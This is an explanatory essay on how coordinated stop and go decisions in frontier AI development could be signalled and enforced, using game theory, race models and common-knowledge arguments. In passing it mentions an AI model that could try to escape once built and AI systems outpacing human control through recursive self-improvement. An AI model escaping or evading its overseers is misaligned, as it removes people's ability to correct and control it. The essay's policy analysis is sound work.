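# Institutions for coordinated stop and go decisions in AI development

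## What a stop or go signal is, and who can give one today

A coordinated pause in AI development is a temporary halt to specified work by several companies at the same time and on the same terms. The relevant companies are the frontier developers, the few that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and Chinese developers are some months behind. People who favour a pause worry that these companies are making their models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. They expect the gap to widen as AI systems do more of the designing and building of their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

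The idea dates back to at least 2023, but the companies' attitude to it shifted in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if named others also stop. Anthropic's was a loose one, because it named no rivals and wrote only of what it expected to do. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November, OpenAI complained in its statement *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards.

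Several companies say they are willing to pause, but nobody is in a position to call a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Anthropic's own admission that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

### Where in a model's life a stop can fall

A call to "stop AI" is vague unless it specifies which work should stop. A developer makes a frontier model in a long training run on a very large number of specialised chips. The run begins with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Further training shapes how the model behaves and how well it carries out tasks. The developer's staff then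 test the model and usually start using it in their own work before the developer releases it to customers.

Outsiders tend to forget the internal use stage, though it may matter most for recursive self-improvement. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An unreleased model can therefore already be speeding up work on the next one, and a ban on releases would not stop that. Harm can also start inside a company. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

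The stage at which development stops also determines whom the stop affects. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT or Claude as before. Stopping only when a model is nearly dangerous has a drawback, she argues, because by then the model exists, and hackers could steal it or it could try to escape.

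According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. His proposal would also make a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt.

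Amodei calls this pacing rather than a pause, by which he means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work keeps up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explained that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm this. By November he had sharpened the contrast with a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That is in tension with his company's June statement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took Amodei to mean a pause by American companies while China carried on, and asked him to say outright whether he would want one that included everybody.

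The two ideas are similar as far as signals are concerned, because a 60-day waiting period is a short stop on one kind of work, and somebody has to say when it is over.

### Signals, and what people confuse them with

A stop signal is a public statement, from a source that all parties watch, that specified AI work should halt now. A go signal is a public statement from such a source that specified work may start, continue or resume.

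Developers "watch" a source when they look to it in deciding what to do and expect their rivals to do the same. "Specified" means that a developer can tell which models and stages the statement covers. A signal does not need the force of law to meet these definitions. A go signal must be announced, not just inferred from the absence of a stop signal. If several companies have paused and nobody announces the end of the pause, the first to restart appears to be cheating even if the danger has passed.

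Expert advice is different from a stop or go signal. A researcher who tells a company that its model is dangerous gives it a reason to stop, but the company then decides, often without its rivals hearing about it. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 that they could not tell whether its new model, Astra, was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A legal order binds the company that receives it, whether or not anyone else knows about it. A government can send one by letter to a single firm. If it published an order to every developer at once, the order would also be a stop signal, but a legal order and a stop signal can each exist without the other.

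An open letter is public and can be quite precise about what should stop. It is a weak signal because no developer has committed to pausing when the signatories ask, or has reason to think its competitors will.

A technical off switch is a means of shutting down a system that is already running, but someone still has to decide to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, addresses both the switch and the decision. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and it would separately let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

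### Three cases

A company can pause its own training, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company disclosed it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better security and alignment than it then had. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued and that the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

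This was a public and fairly specific pause, but it was not a stop signal, because Anthropic was describing its own conduct and asked no one else to halt in response. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which by its own account also hurt its competitive position. The two leading developers held back work within three months of each other, but each chose its own moment, scope and reasons. If they had acted on a common signal, the same sacrifices might have produced a coordinated pause, or at least the start of one.

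In 2023 a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No lab paused, probably because, as Felstead says, none could be confident that the others would follow. The petition was public and specified the work and the duration, so it fails the definition of a signal only because of its source. This suggests that more signatures or sharper wording would not have made it a signal.

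The remaining case, a government blocking a model, is less clear-cut. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could ensure compliance only by switching both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

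The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. The department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

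The directive worked within hours as a legal order to stop, and permission to go followed. But it covered only the release of two products from one company, and Anthropic could continue training. A rival could not have worked out from the news what it should do itself. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new deployments in the industry, but the government did not do so. It dealt with OpenAI separately, asking the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

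### What a pause has to specify

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These three questions are a good test of any proposal, and the rest of the subject can be organized around them.

The trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stop signal. The lifting condition is what must be true before a go signal ends the pause. The adjudicator is the person or body that decides whether either condition holds. Verification is how one party checks that another has stopped. Anthropic treats verification as a separate requirement and expects it to be hard, since a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo.

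None of the three cases does well on these questions. Anthropic set the standard for its winter delay and will decide in January whether it has met it. Rodriguez complains more generally that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Anthropic partly addresses verification with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, though thezvi reports that the labs have not granted the full access they promised. The 2023 letter set an end date for the pause but named no adjudicator. The Commerce Department was a real adjudicator, but it did not disclose its trigger, and it settled the conditions for lifting the stop with the company afterwards. Its one advantage was that anyone can see whether a public model is still on sale, while outsiders cannot see a training run in the same way.

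The proposals that the two companies published on 30 November have different gaps. OpenAI outlines a trigger and a lifting condition. It wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds, and would let them past the first only if people can still monitor what the models do. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Amodei does suggest an adjudicator: he would have the law assign the thresholds to a qualified agency, possibly CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. According to Diario TI, he proposed no values for them.

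### Who can stop what in December 2026

Existing powers fall well short of either proposal. A developer can halt its own work at any time but cannot make others halt, and Felstead warns that an agreement among rivals to halt together might break American antitrust law.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power covers American and Chinese companies if they offer the model in the EU, but it doesn't cover models that developers keep out of the EU market.

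The US government has shown that it can force a released model offline through export controls. For anything broader, it relies mostly on cooperation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that the accord six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. The administration also has a framework for vetting new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

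Congress may change this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give the government explicit power to block unsafe models. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Democrats won both chambers that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what form the party's effort on AI will take.

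The US and Chinese governments have only talked. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline would give neither government any power over the other's companies. None of these four possible issuers can halt work at every frontier developer.

| Possible issuer | What it can stop in December 2026 | What lies beyond its reach |
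|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer | Its own training, internal use and releases | The work of every other developer |
| European Commission | The supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Models that developers keep off the EU market |
| US government | Foreign access to a released American model, through export controls; further restraint by request | Developers outside the United States; training, for which Congress has passed no stop power |
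| US–China incident channel | Nothing: the two governments can only exchange information | All developers in both countries |

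## Why developers who want to slow down keep going

Any frontier developer could halt its own work tomorrow. Several of these developers' leaders say the race is going too fast, but they keep taking part in it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of how this can happen. A stop signal could work in one but would fail in the other.

### Two games

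Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each result is for a developer, counting profit, prestige and the chance of a disaster. A's number comes first.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if, and only if, it expects the other to stop:

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
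| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing (a payoff of 4) than by racing (3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing too (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither developer gains by switching alone. Two developers who would both prefer to pause together (4) can keep racing indefinitely (2), each because the other is racing.

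In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. It takes only one change to the table, which is to raise the payoff for racing while the other pauses from 3 to 5:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now each developer's best choice even if the other pauses, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome. Both would still prefer mutual pausing, which gives each of them 4 instead of 2.

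In the assurance game, a developer needs good reason to expect the others to stop, and a public signal might provide it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that expectation doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will stop still does better by racing. Getting developers to stop then requires changing the payoffs, for example by fining those that race or by catching cheats before they gain much.

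### What the developers say they prefer

The best-known evidence on the incentives developers face is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

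The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Formal company backing is harder to find, and the personal comments published with the statement do not necessarily represent any employer's views. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

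This is weak evidence, because signing committed nobody to anything. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

A bigger problem is that a developer in either game could sign sincerely. In both tables, mutual pausing ranks above mutual racing, which is roughly the preference the signatories expressed. The games differ only in what a developer would do once its rival had actually stopped. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows alone risks defeat, but a lab in the assurance game faces the same risk.

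Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did suggests an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also has an incentive to say this, because its best outcome is for rivals to believe it and pause while it keeps racing.

Preferences also differ between companies. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei and Altman supported pacing. If Zuckerberg means it, Meta may prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing. In an assurance game, one developer with that preference could keep all the others from pausing if it is close enough to the frontier to worry them.

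### "Just stop", and "why would China wait?"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objects that the companies could just stop. They could, since nobody is forcing them to train the next model. But in both tables a developer that pauses while its rival races gets 0, the worst result, so its refusal to pause alone doesn't show that it would refuse the 4 from a joint pause. If Sinofsky means that they could all stop together, they would need a way to check on one another, and they would face the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. He would have a stronger case for short or partial pauses, which set a developer back less. Anthropic's winter delay suggests that a leading company can manage some.

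The economist Christian Catalini asks why China would wait. If only American companies paused, China would have no good reason to. Its developers would carry on and the American lead would shrink. If the pause included China, its decision would depend on what it stood to gain or lose. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, argues that racing is not always a state's best strategy and that a moratorium serves the state's own interest under identifiable conditions. The essay treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

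The blog post *Pause from behind losing heroically* says the trailing side should stop, even if the leader doesn't, when it cannot overtake the leader, the first to reach some threshold will control the world, and it would rather lose to its rival than see AI take over. Racing would then add danger and gain it nothing. I doubt anyone could persuade Beijing of all three premises. A government a few months behind has reason to think it can catch up, and second place is worth a lot unless the winner takes everything.

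In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a true prisoner's dilemma. He considers it harder to resolve than the one in nuclear arms control because states cannot easily separate civilian from military AI or verify restraint, and because entry is cheaper. His evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war are a poor guide to how rivals would behave if an AI catastrophe would harm them all.

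### How recursive self-improvement changes the payoffs

Even if developers are in an assurance game now, they may not stay in one. At present, a developer that pauses for a month while its rival works falls about a month behind. If AI systems did most of the research, the rival's extra month would also give it better AI researchers, which would speed up its later work. The developer that paused would then fall more than a month behind. The payoff for racing alone would rise from 3 to above 4, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

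*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives another reason why developers who want to slow down keep going. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats can usually expect retaliation later, which can make the game behave much like an assurance game. When progress is very rapid, the race is more like a game played once, so the threat of retaliation loses its force.

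In a short forum post, Parker Whitfill doubts that a lead would compound. If OpenAI builds GPT-8 by way of GPT-6 and GPT-7, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead at a fraction of the cost. This works only if the leader lets others use its best model for that purpose, so a leader could prevent it, at least for a while, by keeping the model for its own research.

AI self-improvement also makes racing more dangerous for the racer, which lowers the payoff from racing. Nobody has measured whether this danger or the growing lead affects the payoff more. If the lead does, developers will find it easiest to agree on a pause before AI does most of the research, when the case for pausing looks weakest.

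### The earlier race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

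When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. With n teams and enmity e, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they choose full safety.

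Surprisingly, information about rivals makes disaster more likely in the model. In this example, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent when the two teams can see each other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risk to stay ahead.

Askell and colleagues ask instead when a company will cooperate. Let a be its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect, and let p be the probability it gives to the other's cooperation. It cooperates if

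pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, makes the inequality easier to satisfy. In both tables above, a is 4, b is 0 and d is 2. No probability p satisfies the inequality when c is 5, but a high enough one does when c is 3. Liability and regulation can lower c and d, while a close race between the leading companies raises c. The paper acknowledges that treating cooperation as a yes-or-no choice is a simplification, since companies can invest more or less in safety.

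*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously and see each other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

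The result depends on how much hazard racing creates. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium, and the firms race. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms earn more if both race than if both pace. When both would rather pace, they can keep doing so, because each would see the other speed up and could respond. The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. Over a middle range of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay in finding out is short. This is consistent with the 2013 result, since knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a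 leader to cut corners, while seeing quickly what a rival is doing lets a firm respond.

The model also implies an awkward answer to Catalini. In its pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and a leader close enough to the safety threshold waits for it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. If so, China would keep racing until it caught up, and the United States would have to accept that.

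### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026), a working paper, estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. In its model, three labs pass through a takeoff period that starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

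Using a dangerous model creates risk, and so does advancing quickly to a stronger one. Accumulated safety knowledge reduces both risks. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of fixed value, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

Labs accept a month of delay only if it removes enough risk. Gan measures this risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all labs, they accept a month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard, enough to offset the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75, and delay would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5. The threshold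 is r under a common rule and Nr + κ(N − 1)π in a race, where r is the discount rate, N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning.

Several inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes the prize is half of the industry's value and sets κ so that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. With this κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The first row of this table is therefore an input, and the other rows are results.

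| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

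Each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it takes into account a smaller part of the total risk and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that each lab's contribution to the risk shrinks as others enter. If each new lab instead adds its full risk, research shares can fall as labs are added, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

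In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance a shared frontier, and the lab would bear the full risk of what it added. Gan presents this as an ideal case, since real releases come late, labs hold some findings back and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI, not malicious use of the published findings.

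In Gan's model, a lab that stops alone lowers the chance of catastrophe, but not by much. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the coordinated level, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because they choose their speed only once and cannot punish a cheat as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

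The same equations allow a rough test of the argument about recursive self-improvement, although Gan does not work through this case. Suppose one lab pauses capability research for the first month and then goes at full speed. Consistent with the argument, its rival's lead grows from about 1 percent of the takeoff at the end of that month to about 11 percent when the rival finishes. But the lab that paused finishes only about 11 days after its rival, because its stock of chips kept growing during the pause. The pause puts the lab at a serious disadvantage only if a brief lead in capability is enough to win the prize.

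### What depends on the calibration

Three of Gan's results follow from the model's structure, regardless of its inputs. Racing labs require a larger reduction in risk to justify a month of delay than a common rule would. Adding labs raises their threshold if each lab's share of the risk shrinks accordingly, and full, immediate publication removes the difference between their threshold and the common rule's. Concluding that a higher threshold leads to a faster race requires a further assumption, that a month of delay removes more risk the faster the labs are going. This holds in the baseline but not for every set of inputs.

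All the percentages and dates depend on the calibration. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 points rather than 69. If a head start matters half as much for the prize, three racing labs put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. With the effect of a head start held fixed, labs put the maximum of 95 percent into capability research in a 12-month takeoff and 33 percent in a 36-month one.

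How rivals react when one lab slows down is especially sensitive to the assumed value of the prize. If three labs start level and one slows slightly, the others also slow when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up when it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the value exactly at this threshold.

No value of κ makes labs settle at 50 percent if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, though these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed. If the full-speed risk were that low, labs would go past 50 percent even with no prize for arriving first, because of impatience and the risk each lab leaves to the others.

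## What a public signal can add

In the assurance game, a developer pauses if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival pausing. Pausing earns 4 if the rival also pauses and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 4p. Racing earns 3 if the rival pauses and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to exceed 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pause will keep racing, even though it would prefer a joint pause.

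Coordinating a pause is harder with more developers. Suppose there are five, and pausing is worthwhile for each only if all the others pause too. Each developer will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other four all will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each of them about 90 percent likely to pause, because the fourth root of 2/3 is 0.904. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely to pause, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent, so all five developers could keep racing even if they all want a pause and are fairly sure of one another.

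A private warning gives a developer no reason to expect its rivals to stop, but a public stop signal from a trusted source raises every developer's expectations at once. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals is 50 percent likely to pause, it puts the chance of all four pausing at 6 percent. If the signal raises the 50 percent to 95, that chance becomes 81 percent, which is enough for the developer to pause too.

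A signal also links the developers' decisions, because they may all depend on whether the industry heeds the signal's source. Without that link, the chance that a developer's four rivals all pause is the product of four separate probabilities. A developer that sees an 80 percent chance that all four heed the source, and a 20 percent chance that none do, has reason to pause. The source's record therefore matters a great deal, because a developer can judge from past signals whether its rivals will pause instead of guessing about each one.

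### Common knowledge

People have common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows until somebody says it aloud.

An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Nobody moves after the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face, known that she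 was the messy one, and wiped her face. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring.

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, as part of an account of social conventions. Lewis thought people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. The political scientist Michael Chwe later applied the idea to advertising. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) summarises his findings that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach a large audience, and that they are more likely to do so for products with a social side. Someone deciding whether to buy such a product cares whether other people have seen the advertisement too.

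Private messages are a poor substitute for a public announcement. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, analysed two players who must coordinate when only one of them learns their situation. His argument carries over to two developers, A and B, with the payoffs above. Suppose that a pause makes sense only if a danger has appeared, which is unlikely, and that only A can find out whether it has. If A finds a danger, its computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually breaks off.

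If B receives nothing, there is probably no danger, and B races. Now suppose A has sent its message but received no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. A therefore sees less than a 1/2 chance that B got the message and will pause. A needs at least a 2/3 chance to pause itself, so it races. If B gets no answer to its confirmation, it can reason about A in the same way, and it races too. The argument repeats at every step, so both developers race even after a hundred confirmations.

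Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and real executives would surely not follow the reasoning through a hundred steps. But the first steps are realistic. An executive who privately tells a rival she is ready to pause and hears nothing back has good reason to hesitate. A series of small meetings may not solve the problem either. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, finds that the result can still hold when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

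Even a public announcement may not create common knowledge in the strict sense, since somebody might have missed it. Paternotte, in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, proposes a more realistic definition and shows that it is equivalent to probabilistic common belief, which roughly means that people are confident of a fact, confident that others are confident of it, and so on. That is enough for a pause, because a developer needs only a probability above 2/3.

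### The traffic light

The game theorist Robert Aumann described how players can coordinate by using an outside signal that recommends an action to each of them. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring their recommendation while everyone else follows theirs. A traffic light is the usual example. Drivers do best to stop on red because they expect the cross traffic to go, and to go on green because they expect it to stop. Most drivers would have reason to obey even if nobody were fined.

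A stop or go signal could work the same way in the assurance game, where each developer does best to match its rival, but only if everyone is watching the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a pedestrian who doesn't notice a red light and causes a small traffic jam, even though all the motorists saw the light.

A stop signal needs more trust than a go signal. A developer pauses only if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to pause, so it restarts once it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the rival has restarted. With five developers, each one restarts if it thinks each of the other four has about a 10 percent chance of having restarted. A rumour could therefore end a pause far more easily than start one. A recognised go signal helps prevent this because, until someone issues it, each developer has some reason to believe that the others are still waiting.

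A signal doesn't have to be accurate to coordinate people. Morris and Shin cite economic research on "sunspots", signals unrelated to the underlying facts that still move markets because people expect one another to react. A baseless alarm from a trusted source could halt AI development as effectively as a justified one.

### When a signal is not enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, a signal works only if something else, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs. Suppose each developer that races after a stop signal loses f. Racing then earns 5 − f if the rival pauses and 2 − f if it doesn't, so pausing is better when p, the probability that the rival pauses, is greater than 2 − f. A penalty of 4/3 lowers this threshold to 2/3, the same as in the assurance game, and a signal can then make pausing the better choice by raising p above it. If f is 2, a developer pauses if it sees any chance that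 its rival will.

Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine times the chance of getting caught. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, the fine has to be twice as large as it would be if they detected every one.

### Contracts that bind only if enough parties sign

An assurance contract binds its signatories only if enough parties sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that must build a dike to hold back a river. A dike that is too low is useless. The table shows one resident's payoff under three rules.

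| Rule | Resident helps, others don't | Nobody helps | Everybody helps | Others help, resident doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come forward | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

With no contract, the town is in a prisoner's dilemma. Starting work only if enough people volunteer removes the risk of wasted effort, but a resident still does better by leaving the work to others. Requiring everyone to agree removes that temptation too and turns the dilemma into an assurance game.

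The same rule would help developers. Suppose two developers in a prisoner's dilemma can sign a binding contract to pause. It takes effect only if both sign, so neither can end up pausing alone or racing while the other pauses. Each gets a payoff of 4 if the contract takes effect and 2 otherwise. If signing doesn't itself lower a developer's payoff, the developer has reason to sign if it sees any chance that the other will. If signing lowers its payoff by 0.2, through legal fees or awkward questions from investors, it needs a 10 percent chance that the contract will take effect. If there were five developers and all had to sign, it would have to think each of the others about 56 percent likely to sign, compared with 90 percent for a pause without a contract.

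The contract works only if it is binding. Somebody has to detect and punish a signatory that races, and the contract would have to survive the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. The design also has a weakness, because "nobody signs" remains a stable outcome. If signing carries even a small disadvantage, a developer that expects the others to refuse will refuse too.

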